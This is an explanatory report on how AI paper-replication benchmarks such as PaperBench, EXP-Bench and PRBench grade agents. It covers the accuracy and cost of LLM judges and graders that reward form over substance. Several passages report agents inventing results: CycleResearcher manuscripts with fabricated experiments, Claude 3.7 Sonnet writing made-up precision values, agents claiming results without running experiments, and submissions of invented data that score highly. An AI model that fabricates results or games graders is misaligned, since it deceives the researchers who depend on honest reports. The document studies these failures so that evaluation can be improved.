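The automated judge costs $66 a submission, or about 16 cents a leaf. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. Even with the judge, grading three attempts at each of the 20 papers costs nearly $4,000. Most of the cost comes from rereading the paper and the files for every leaf, which adds up to about 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per submission.

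Starace and colleagues tried to reduce the cost of grading by pruning the rubric tree so that the judge had fewer decisions to make. They cut the tree off at a chosen depth and merged the requirements below each cut into one, which the judge scored between 0 and 1.

Starace and colleagues report this test for one submission, an attempt to replicate a reinforcement-learning method called RICE, whose rubric has 361 leaves. Pruning the rubric tree at the third level cut the cost of grading to a tenth, and the overall score stayed close to the one from grading every leaf. They call the result preliminary and say that pruning gave unsatisfactory results in some cases.

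A judge can produce a matching total for a submission while misgrading its parts, because errors in different subtrees can cancel out. Pruning also lets the judge decide how much each requirement counts within a subtree, including how much a submission loses for a missing result. In the full tree, the rubric writers' weights determine this. If a subtree mixes code with results, a reader can no longer see which of them earned the credit.

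Starace and colleagues expect that better judges will need less detailed rubrics. That would save a lot of work but make scores depend more on the judge.

### Graders that give credit for form

A grader can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, using ComtradeBench, a benchmark that some of them had built. Its agents download simulated trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates, and submit the cleaned records with a summary and a log. A fixed program with no language model awards up to 100 points across six categories.

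The largest category, correctness, compares the number of records submitted with the number that the agent's summary declares. It never checks whether the records are real. The robustness category gives credit for logging a retry, even if the retry retrieved nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran three prepared submissions through the scorer, all with the same tidy log:

| Submission | Correctness (out of 30) | Robustness (out of 15) | Total (out of 100) | F1 against the true records |
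|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 18 | 15 | 64.8 | 0 |
| 2,345 invented records | 30 | 15 | 98.7 | 0 |
| 2,345 correct records | 30 | 15 | 98.7 | 1 |

The scorer halves the credit in two other categories when correctness is low, but this lowered the empty submission's score by only about 12 points. In another test, a submission with correct records but a contradictory summary lost about 40 points, while one with invented data and a consistent summary lost none.

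A second fault, which the study's title refers to, hid the first. ComtradeBench's standard software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the records for the model. A script with no language model scored 96.8, compared with 97.5 for Kimi and Claude.

Zhang and colleagues then tested seven models on one task. When they replaced only the scorer, all seven still tied, because the software had submitted identical records for each of them. When they kept the old scorer but made the models do the work themselves, Llama-3.3-70B received 52 points despite getting nothing right. With both changes, accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.

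This is an extreme case, since only one of the nine agent benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, ComtradeBench, graded form alone, and six mainly checked outcomes. PaperBench's judge also reads the substance of the code and would give an empty repository no credit. PaperBench is closer to this case when a submission consists of well-organised code that doesn't work, because the judge has no outcome to check when it grades the rubric's leaf requirements for code.

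Language models that review whole manuscripts have a similar problem. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) reduced each of eight outstanding papers from ICML 2025 to a specification of its hypotheses, experiments, metrics and main findings. Six automated research systems, most of which used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, produced 45 manuscripts from these specifications and failed in three other attempts. The study excluded eight manuscripts that were under three pages. Three automated reviewers from a conference for AI-written research assessed the other 37, and the conference's review process accepted ten.

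Three people then reviewed each of those ten, knowing that a machine had written it. In 59% of these reviews, the reviewer found fabricated or unsupported claims in the manuscript. One accepted manuscript still had placeholders for the dataset and metric names in its experiments section.

Human and automated overall ratings correlated at only 0.29. The correlations were much higher for soundness (0.77) and importance of the contribution (0.84), so the automated reviewers may have identified some of the same weaknesses but given them too little weight in the overall rating. These figures are very rough because they come from just ten manuscripts, all of which the automated reviewers had already accepted.

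People can also miss invented results when they only read the manuscript. One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, runs no experiments, so any results it reports from them are made up. Yet only 33% of the human reviews of its manuscripts reported fabricated or unsupported claims, the lowest rate of any system. Its manuscripts also received slightly better ratings than the others'. Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the experiments behind the manuscripts, so the true rate of fabrication is probably higher than 59%.

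### Are newer judges better?

Newer judges have scored above 0.83 on other rubrics. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937 on the research plans in *Idea2Plan*. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with experts on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions and had an F1 of 0.904. Those decisions came from only 12 attempts, though, and grading plans or spreadsheets doesn't require judging whether machine-learning code is correct. These scores therefore don't show that judges have improved by a similar amount on code, where the earlier score was 0.72.

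In tests closer to replication, automated judges still seem much worse at judging whether an experiment was sound than at checking that files exist and are in order. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that assesses the code and data published with a paper. The agent matched human assessments 84.6% of the time on code and environment, but only 38.0% on experimental rigour.

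*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to recent scientific papers, gives an example of the same difficulty. Its judge confidently rated one paper's engagement with earlier work as substantive because the paper compared its method with several others. A human expert agreed that the paper made these comparisons but objected that they didn't explain why the method was designed the way it was.

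Automated judges can agree more closely with a human when they see a reference solution. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, the grades that agents gave data-conversion code had a correlation of only about 0.25 with a human evaluator's, which rose to about 0.50 when the agents could see a human's solution. But the agents with that solution agreed with each other more (0.726) than with the human, so they seem to have shared a standard that differed from the human's. Averaging the grades of several such judges would reduce random variation but not remove the shared bias.

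A newer model isn't always a better judge. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers replication in the social sciences, GPT-4o's grades correlated with human grades at 0.659, and GPT-5's at 0.525.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. Every model tested in *Idea2Plan* was too lenient. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with experts on 40 runs and found the evaluator slightly too strict. The experts couldn't see the evaluator's grades, and 80% of the paired scores were within one point of each other on a five-point scale.

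The choice of judge can greatly change a pass rate. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) regraded 30 submissions from *Into the Unknown* with a judge from another company, using the same instructions and rubric. The new judge passed twice as many submissions on research integrity as the official one had. Both judges ranked the companies whose models wrote the submissions in the same order.

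*MBABench-2.0* also found rankings more stable than scores. When a stricter judge based on Anthropic's Fable graded the same 303 attempts, GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 was 11.6 points instead of 11.3. So two agents' scores are reasonably comparable if the same judge graded both, but may not be comparable at all if different judges did.

The same judge can grade the same submission differently from one run to the next. *Into the Unknown* had judges grade the same submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. A judge whose grades often vary adds noise to every comparison, though consistent grades may still be wrong.

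### Judges that can run code

A judge that can run code could address SimpleJudge's main weakness. *AJ-Bench* (2026) compared judges that only read a record of an agent's work with judges that could also act in the agent's environment, for example by opening its files. In one experiment with four models, being able to act improved every model's judging on most task types. The tasks covered search, file management and presentations, so the size of the benefit for replication is uncertain.

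Some replication projects already use such judges. The judge in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* can rerun an agent's code. The auditor in Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues' *RECLAIM* (2026) recomputes metrics from saved outputs, and it reached an F1 of 0.82 against human graders. That score measures a different skill from SimpleJudge's 0.83, because the auditor was deciding whether a whole paper's target result was reproduced.

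A judge that runs the code can still miss that a reported number comes from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A simple search for each number in the files would have accepted at least 87% of these misattributed claims.

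Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also checks whether the text around a number points to the right result. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the rest to a proper source. A language model given the same evidence found more of the valid claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. A grader that gave credit only for certified numbers would rarely reward a wrong number, but it would deny credit for many valid ones.

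## PaperBench Code-Dev: grading code that is never run

PaperBench Code-Dev is a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code requirements. An agent still writes a repository from the text of a paper, but the graders never run it. Submission A from the earlier example, which contains correct code for every experiment but no results from running it, would score 100%. Submission B, which fully replicates half of the paper, would score 50%.

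Starace and colleagues released Code-Dev with the full benchmark and expected people to use it as a rough first indication of performance. Developers have since built systems specifically for turning papers into code and ranked them by Code-Dev score. Scores rose from 43.4% for o1 in 2025 to 73.7% for a system published in August 2026. Most of these systems have no score on the full benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much better they are at replicating papers.

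### The case for skipping the run

Without experiments to run, neither the agent nor the graders need a GPU. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading costs fall from $66 to about $10 a paper. They also expect agents to need about half the time, which would halve the $400 cost of an o1 attempt. One attempt at each of the 20 papers would then cost about $4,200 including grading, instead of $9,300.

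The saving matters most to people developing an agent, because they have to regrade it after every change. In *RePro*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2025) graded their system's code on all 20 papers, before revision and after each of five rounds of revision. At $10 each, those 120 gradings would cost $1,200. Full grading would cost about $7,900, plus the GPU time for 120 runs.

Code-Dev can also distinguish between agents before they can earn much credit for execution or results. In 2025, agents earned almost none, so nearly all the differences between their scores came from the code leaves.

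### How well it predicts the full score

For o1, the scores on Code-Dev and on the full benchmark had a correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.48. The line that best fits them is:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

The squared correlation is 0.48² = 0.23, so the line explains 23% of the variation in full scores. This is why Starace and colleagues call the correlation weak and describe Code-Dev as a noisy indication.

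The correlation is also imprecise. Starace and colleagues do not state how many pairs of scores they used. If they compared o1's averages on the 20 papers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.76.

The unexplained 77% may come mainly from differences between o1's attempts at the same paper, the judge's mistakes, and rubrics that give code very different shares of the weight. The gap between writing code and getting it to work is probably not the main reason, because o1 earned nearly all of its full score from code. The correlation could be higher or lower for an agent that earns substantial credit for execution and results.

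### Three systems that write code from papers

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a paper and a growing codebase contain more text than a model can use well at once. One of DeepCode's agents maps the paper's structure, and another extracts its algorithms, equations and settings. A planning agent combines their notes into a blueprint of the files to write. DeepCode then writes one file at a time, keeping a short summary of each finished file instead of rereading all the earlier code. It can also look up similar code in related repositories.

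With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode scored 73.5%. On five of the papers, it scored about 85%, compared with 59% for Claude Code and 58% for Cursor, two commercial coding tools using the same model. The file summaries seem to explain much of this performance. When Li and colleagues replaced them with a simple rule that dropped old messages, scores on three papers fell from 70–92% to 33–43%.

DeepCode runs its code, but only to find and fix errors. It tries the main programs on automatically generated test data and uses the error messages to guide repairs. The judge then grades the repository without running it, and nobody compares its results with the paper's. The repairs fixed misspelled variable names, missing dependencies and wrong command-line arguments, any of which can stop a program from working. Yet on three papers, the checking and repair stage raised scores only from 69–81% to 73–84%.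 On the full benchmark, the same repairs could decide whether a submission earns any credit for execution or results.

RePro checks code against a list of requirements without ever running it. It splits a paper's details into about 900 facts, then filters these to an average of 164 requirements that a reviewer could check by reading code. OpenAI's o3-mini writes the code, and DeepSeek-V3 marks each requirement as a pass or a fail and explains why. o3-mini then revises the code, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

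This checklist closely resembles PaperBench's own rubrics. It covers 79% of their code requirements, although RePro never sees the rubrics, and the instructions for RePro's checker closely follow those for PaperBench's judge. Four rounds of revision raised the score from 52.8% to 62.6%, and a fifth lowered it to 61.4%. Zhou and colleagues chose four rounds using the same 20 papers on which the score is measured, so 62.6% is probably slightly too high.

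The method is legitimate, since the checklist comes entirely from the paper, and RePro got many details right that an earlier system, PaperCoder, had missed. In one case, PaperCoder used a simple threshold where the paper ranks candidates and keeps the top few. But revising code until a model approves it also favours code that merely looks convincing to a model. Without running the code, nobody can tell how much of the ten-point gain comes from such code.

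The judge can also penalise good code. On one paper, RePro failed 88 requirements that PaperCoder had passed. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of these failures to judging errors, partly because the judge rejected a correct function that had an unexpected name. A validation script that tested only one dataset also made related requirements fail across six datasets. That seems more like a real bug, which a test run might have revealed.

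*HiRAS* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts manager agents in charge of specialised agents that plan the work, analyse each component, write the code and run it. The managers inspect the files after each step and can send work back, for example by returning a crashed program to the coding agent with the error. HiRAS is the only one of these three systems with published scores on both the full benchmark and Code-Dev.

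| System | Feedback during the work | Best Code-Dev score | Did graders run the code and check results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | Code review and errors from test runs | 73.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | No |
| RePro | A checklist made from the paper | 62.6% (o3-mini) | No |
| HiRAS | Managers' inspections and errors from test runs | 64.1% (Claude Sonnet) | Yes, but only for versions using two other models |

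*ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines a list of requirements with test runs and reaches 73.7%, the highest of the more recent scores, using the same model as DeepCode, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It made one attempt per paper, and DeepCode's score has a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the two systems are effectively tied.

Hu and colleagues also compare ReproAgent with PaperBench's original agents, but the figures they use for those agents match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the full benchmark. On a paper about pruning language models, they compare ReproAgent's 67.8% for code alone with the original agent's 16.6% for code, execution and results together. This exaggerates the improvement, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher on code than overall.

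### Does DeepCode beat human experts?

Li and colleagues report that DeepCode surpasses human experts, averaging 75.9% on three papers compared with 72.4% for the best human attempts. Both scores cover only code leaves, but the humans also had to spend part of their time running experiments and matching results. DeepCode has no score for execution or results.

Even as a comparison of code, the result is close to a tie. DeepCode leads by 3.5 points, and the margin of error on its average is 4.5. The judge is also less accurate on code than on anything else it grades. But the comparison favours the humans, since it sets the best of three people against DeepCode's average. DeepCode probably wrote code that the judge rated about as highly as the best human code on these papers. That is impressive, but it doesn't show that DeepCode replicated the papers equally well.

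Li and colleagues describe 72.4% as the humans' replication score and 42.4% as o1's, but both figures cover only code and are far above the scores on the full rubric.

### What happened when graders ran the code

Hong and colleagues graded HiRAS and two earlier systems, PaperCoder and AutoReproduce, on both versions of PaperBench with the same judge, GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table shows the predictions from the line fitted to o1's scores.

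| System and model | Code-Dev | Full benchmark | Full score predicted from o1's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRAS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.1 | 21.5 | 24.4 |
| AutoReproduce, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.8 | 17.1 | 21.1 |
| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.9 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| HiRAS, Qwen3-Coder | 34.3 | 19.1 | 20.4 |
| AutoReproduce, Qwen3-Coder | 26.3 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| PaperCoder, Qwen3-Coder | 26.2 | 11.5 | 16.8 |

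Every system scored lower than the line predicts, with a full PaperBench score between 43% and 56% of its Code-Dev score. Code leaves carry roughly half of PaperBench's total weight, so they would contribute about that much on their own. Even HiRAS, which has an agent for running programs, probably earned little credit for execution and results.

Code-Dev does better at ranking systems. Across all ten combinations of system and model that Hong and colleagues tested, including simplified versions of HiRAS, average scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark have a correlation of 0.92. That is much higher than o1's 0.48, partly because averaging over 20 papers removes a lot of noise. But HiRAS with Qwen3-Coder scored below AutoReproduce with DeepSeek-V3.1 on Code-Dev and above it on the full benchmark.

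These full scores are rough, because GPT-4o-mini was the weakest judge that Starace and colleagues tested and did little better than random marking on execution leaves. The choice of judge also affects scores on Code-Dev itself, where HiRAS with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 57.4% with o3-mini as the judge and 43.1% with GPT-4o-mini.

Hong and colleagues attribute most failures to problems running the code. Only 3 of 110 attempts with DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to produce a structured codebase, but many programs broke because their files did not import each other correctly. Others failed while setting up software or downloading models and datasets.

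Hong and colleagues' clearest example is a repository for a paper on classifier-free guidance, a way of making a language model follow its prompt more closely. The repository scored 69.7% on Code-Dev and 11.3% on the full benchmark, a drop they largely blame on faulty imports. But in an additive rubric, a failed run cannot take away credit for code. So either code carries at most 16% of the weight in this paper's rubric, or the marks on the code leaves changed between the two gradings. Hong and colleagues graded the full benchmark only with GPT-4o-mini, so if the 69.7% came from o3-mini, part of the drop is due to the change of judge.

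### What a high score leaves untested

A high Code-Dev score means that a judge found what looked like correct implementations of most of the code requirements, by weight. To earn a high score, a system has to work out what a long technical paper describes and write code for most of it. The score doesn't show whether the files work together, whether training succeeds or whether the results match the paper.

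A judge can also credit code that doesn't exist. Hong and colleagues used o3-mini to give repositories a single mark out of 5 on another benchmark, Paper2Code. Empty repositories averaged 3.89. Repositories with only configuration and documentation files averaged 4.67, close to the 4.75 for the original authors' code. When the judge was also given the number of files in each repository, the empty ones scored 1. PaperBench's judge is much less likely to make this mistake because it checks one specific requirement at a time.

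Broken code is harder to spot than missing code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes an incident in which trained versions of a model produced many answers that Python could not parse. Judges still gave these versions high scores, but tests that ran the code showed the damage. This was a single incident with an unknown cause, so it does not show how often judges miss such errors.

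But running the code isn't enough. Hu and colleagues point out that a program can run and give plausible results even if it replaces the paper's algorithm with a generic one. Someone reading the code could notice a substitution that a test run might not reveal. This is a good reason to keep code leaves in a rubric, but not to drop the other leaves.

Unlike Code-Dev, *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) runs the generated code and measures how far its performance falls short of the official implementation's. Code that won't run counts as zero performance, so a nearly finished repository with one bad import does no better than an empty one.

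Simpler checks could catch some of these failures without that harshness. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* recommends reporting the share of answers that parse alongside any score from a judge. A syntax check would not have caught HiRAS's faulty imports, but trying to start the main program probably would have, even on a machine without a GPU.

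## EXP-Bench: separate scores against fully correct experiments

A benchmark can report scores for code, execution and results separately instead of adding them into one total. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scored agents on designing an experiment, writing its code, getting the code to run and drawing a conclusion. It also counted the experiments that were correct in every respect. The two best agents averaged between 13% and 35% on the separate scores, but they got everything right in only about one experiment in 200. Much of this gap arises because a fully correct experiment has to get every part right at once.

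### One experiment at a time

EXP-Bench consists of 461 tasks from 51 papers published in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. For each task, the agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's own repository, with the scripts that answer the question removed. It must describe its experimental design, write the missing code, run it and report a conclusion. This is easier than a PaperBench task because the agent starts with much of the original code and has only one question to answer. But the agent has much less time, at most 40 minutes on a machine with four Nvidia A40 GPUs.

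One task concerns HEAL, a system in which several vehicles pool their sensor data to detect objects. The task tests whether HEAL still works well when the vehicles' estimates of their own positions are slightly wrong. The agent has to write a script that adds four levels of noise to the positions and headings, runs the detector at each level and records its precision.

Language models drafted the tasks by extracting questions and conclusions from the papers, finding the scripts behind them and turning those scripts into lists of requirements. People then checked the tasks, which eventually took about 20 minutes a paper, compared with many tens of hours for each PaperBench rubric.

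The tasks contain 12,737 separately gradable items, or about 28 per task. The code requirements follow the original scripts closely and count equally. In the HEAL task, reading the command-line options earns the same credit as calculating the detector's precision, because each is one of 14 steps.

### Four scores and a gate

| Score | What earns credit | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Naming the right variables to hold constant, change and measure | Share of items met |
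| Implementation | Code changes that meet the task's requirements | Share of items met |
| Execution | Code that runs in a clean environment and produces the expected outputs | Pass or fail |
| Conclusion | An answer that matches the paper's | Pass or fail |

OpenAI's o3-mini judges everything except execution. It grades the implementation by reading the code changes, and in PaperBench it was least accurate at this kind of judgement.

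Before scoring, o3-mini monitors each attempt by reading the log of the agent's work. It discards the attempt if the agent opened the paper, looked at other versions of the repository or used fake or hard-coded data. In one attempt at the HEAL task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an evaluation script much like the original, but its main script wrote made-up precision values into the results files. A judge that read only the evaluation script could have given this attempt a lot of credit.

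The conclusion score is easier to earn without doing the experiment. In the HEAL task, the agent has to determine whether the system stays robust, but the method outline includes discussing how certain components "contribute to HEAL's robustness". An agent could guess the expected answer from that wording alone. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in DiscoveryBench, which tests agents on forming hypotheses from data. Meta's Llama-3 scored 11.5 on it without the data and 12.1 when it could write code to analyse them.

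### The scores

Kon and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent software, and the table gives percentages for five of them. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, and IterativeAgent is the PaperBench agent that discourages the model from stopping early.

| Model and agent | Design | Implementation | Execution | Conclusion | Implementation and execution both correct | Everything correct | Attempts checked for execution |
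|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, OpenHands | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 420 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 0.4 | 235 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, OpenHands | 18.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands | 20.6 | 26.2 | 9.3 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 237 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, IterativeAgent | 6.4 | 20.6 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 111 |

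The 0.5% for o3-mini corresponds to two experiments out of 420, and the 0.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to one out of 235. The other five combinations, including the two missing from the table, completed none.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

The design and implementation scores are average proportions, while the "everything correct" column counts only fully correct tasks. Requiring every item to be correct lowers the figure sharply, as it does on Harvey's legal benchmark. With 28 independent items per task, an agent that met each one 90% of the time would complete about 5% of the tasks.

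If the four scores were independent pass rates, o3-mini would get everything right 0.12% of the time (0.184 × 0.203 × 0.150 × 0.210) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.25%. These estimates are probably too high even under that assumption, because the design and implementation scores include credit for partly correct work. The actual rates, 0.5% and 0.4%, are slightly higher than the estimates, but with only three successes in total, the difference could easily be chance.

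The agents were weak at each of the four stages, which is enough to explain the near-zero completion rates without assuming that combining the stages added a further difficulty.

The average doesn't always predict the completion rate this well. Zhang and colleagues cite SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems that each divide into about four subproblems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the full problems. If its successes on subproblems had been independent, it would have solved only about 0.3% of the full problems, so they must have clustered on the easier problems.

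### Where the credit disappears

The combined score for implementation and execution helps show where attempts failed. About 63 of o3-mini's 420 attempts ran, but only 12 of these implemented the experiment correctly, while the rest were incomplete or incorrect. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 78 of 235 attempts ran, and 35 of these had a correct implementation. About 15 of Nova Pro's attempts ran, and none of these had a correct implementation.

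Code that runs is weak evidence of success on other benchmarks too. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, Zhang and colleagues report that one Claude-based agent produced a valid program for 92.2% of tasks but succeeded on only 32.4%.

Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35 correct, working implementations, only one also had a correct design and conclusion, which made it a fully correct experiment. For o3-mini, two of 12 did. Sonnet was about five times as likely as o3-mini to produce a correct, working implementation, yet the two models' final scores are almost identical.

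Some of Sonnet's losses may be due to how it described its work. The design score depends on the variables an agent lists, and the reference list for HEAL includes the method of combining the vehicles' data, although the question is only about noise. An agent could run the right experiment and still fail the task because it left that variable off its list.

Kon and colleagues favour combined scores partly because they vary less than the separate ones. An execution pass is more meaningful if the code is also correct, and a correct conclusion is more convincing if the design is sound. But lower variability isn't good evidence that combined scores are better, because a pass rate close to zero automatically has low variance.

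### Adding one condition at a time

Kon and colleagues also applied the criteria cumulatively to the attempts they had checked for execution:

| Conditions applied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Monitor | 20.6% |
| Monitor, design and conclusion | 3.7% |
| Monitor, design, conclusion and implementation | 0.4% |
| All of these and execution | 0.2% |

The final 0.2% is consistent with the main results, since three successes among all 1,414 checked attempts also make 0.2%.

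The 20.6% is harder to interpret. If it is the share of attempts that passed the monitor, about four in five attempts used fake data or broke another rule. That would be a more serious finding than the low completion rate, but Kon and colleagues do not state this explicitly. They also describe checking execution only after discarding attempts that failed the monitor, in which case all of the checked attempts should have passed it.

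The order of the conditions affects how important each one looks. Execution lowers the score by only 0.2 points because it is applied last, after almost every attempt has already failed. If it were applied straight after the monitor, it might lower the score far more. The final score would be the same in any order, so the sequence shows how few attempts meet every condition but not which condition holds agents back most.

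### What went wrong

To find the causes of failure, Kon and colleagues collected 3,238 observations about errors. A language model grouped these into 361 types, so some types overlap. The percentages below are shares of the failures within each stage.

In implementation, the most common failure was a missing essential component (39.7%), such as a validation step or a training technique. In execution, 29.4% of failures came from a badly configured software environment, which often lacked basic libraries such as PyTorch, and 23.8% came from faulty scripts or missing files. These execution problems can stop an otherwise good experiment, but they are probably much easier to fix than a misunderstanding of the method.

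Conclusions most often failed because content was missing (26.2%) or the agent misinterpreted its results (19.7%). In one case, an agent claimed that a technique improved a compressed model but didn't compare the model with and without it. In experiment design, agents left out required variables (19.8%) or listed them incompletely or in the wrong category (16.1%).

The separate scores can help a developer decide whether to improve the agent's software setup or its understanding of experiments. A completion rate of 0.5% shows only that the agent isn't ready to work alone.

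### Too strict to rank the agents

With so few successes, the strict score can't separate the agents. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 1.7% for o3-mini and nearly zero to 2.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. EXP-Bench nevertheless ranks agents by this score and breaks ties with the conclusion score, which an agent can earn by guessing more easily than any other. As a result, Nova Pro with OpenHands ranks third, although it never produced a correct implementation that ran.

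Requiring every item to be correct also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of correct items at random, a flawless attempt with 28 items would pass only 57% of the time. At o3-mini's success rate, about 96% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures, so the strict score would be nearly useless as a GRPO reward for these agents.

The partial scores have the opposite problem. Kon and colleagues found that agents using OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment and still scored well on design and implementation. IterativeAgent tended to work longer but less effectively. The partial scores therefore reward work that looks plausible even when the experiment wasn't run, so they are weak evidence that an agent can answer a research question. The combined score for implementation and execution is probably the most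 useful number in the table, because it excludes code that doesn't run and still shows clear differences between agents.

### Newer models

These results are from early 2025, and the ICLR 2026 version of the paper (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still gives a 0.5% success rate for complete experiments. The best evidence on newer models comes from E2E-Bench-Hard, part of the *AstaBench* (2025) suite of tests for scientific agents. Agents in this benchmark receive a research idea, run the experiments and write a report, without starter code from a published paper.

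A judge checks each requirement against the report, the code and the output files, and gives credit only if all three are consistent. The total score is still the sum of the credit for each requirement. According to Zhang and colleagues, in 16% of judgements a requirement looked satisfied in the report but the code or files contradicted it. Their control agent, Faker, runs no experiments. It still earned partial credit, but it completed no whole task.

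Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026) reports that the institute's best agent in 2025 typically completed 60–70% of the required steps but only 3% of the tasks on E2E-Bench-Hard. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the suite's end-to-end category, while GPT-5.5 did well on coding and data analysis but struggled with the hardest end-to-end projects. Ai2 had also switched to a judge that more reliably penalises invented results and placeholder code.

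Completion rates have since risen, though much less than the average score. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, report an average score of 81.6% for their system, which used a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The system met every requirement on 4 of 40 tasks (10%). Each task took an average of 9.7 hours and cost about $15.

The arithmetic is similar to EXP-Bench's. The system met 416 of 507 requirements (82.1%), and tasks had an average of 12.7 requirements each. If meeting each requirement were independent of meeting the others, the system would complete about 8% of the tasks, or three of the 40. The 10% completion rate therefore adds little to what the 82.1% average implies.

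The system's omissions are more informative. Li and colleagues found that the main gaps were in repeated runs, external models and data, specified metrics, and ablation studies, which remove one part of a method to test whether it matters. Without repeated runs or ablations, an agent can produce a working experiment and a complete-looking report with weak evidence for its conclusion.

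## PRBench: most of the weight on numerical results

PRBench, a set of 30 physics papers for agents to replicate, bases 60% of the score on whether the agent's numbers are right. PaperBench bases roughly half of its score on code that may never run. In early 2026 the best agent on PRBench scored 34%, and no agent completed any task by the benchmark's own standard. Even with PRBench's weights, 21.4 of the best agent's 34 points came from something other than correct data.

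### Physics papers with reference outputs

More than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics contributed the tasks, which cover 11 subfields. They chose papers whose main results come from simulation or numerical modelling, usually with five to ten figures or tables to reproduce. The agent must read the paper, write the program from scratch and produce the data behind those figures. PRBench calls this reproduction, although the agent gets none of the original code. Experts replicated every paper first, so each task has reference outputs, which the agent never sees.

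The reference outputs are tables of numbers, because models often misread the axes of a plot. Each task sets its own tolerance, which is looser for methods that involve random sampling. The agent works in a sealed environment with a time limit of between 13 minutes and six hours. When it has finished, a second agent receives the reference data and grades the work on four dimensions:

score = 0.05 × method understanding + 0.30 × code correctness + 0.60 × data accuracy + 0.05 × completeness

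Under PRBench, Submission A from the earlier example, which has all of the code and no results, would earn 35 to 40 points out of 100, depending on how much completeness credit it lost for the missing files. Submission B, which fully replicates half of the paper, would earn 50 and rank higher.

PRBench's weighting also gives the most weight to the kind of grading that PaperBench's judge did best, comparing results with a claim. But in PRBench a language model still makes that comparison. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of physics research, lists PRBench among the benchmarks with no deterministic verifier, meaning a program that checks the numbers the same way every time.

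### No task completed

The first agent in the table is OpenAI's Codex tool running GPT-5.3-Codex. The other five models ran in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

| Agent | Method (5%) | Code (30%) | Data (60%) | Completeness (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenCode | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
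| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

Every agent did far better at describing the method and handing in the requested files than at getting the numbers right. The best agent earned 8.5 points, a quarter of its score, from method understanding and completeness, which together have a tenth of the weight. It earned 12.9 points from code and 12.6 from data, although data has twice the weight of code. Giving easy dimensions a low weight limits how much they can compensate for poor results on hard ones, but doesn't prevent it, because agents can earn nearly all of the easy credit and very little of the hard credit.

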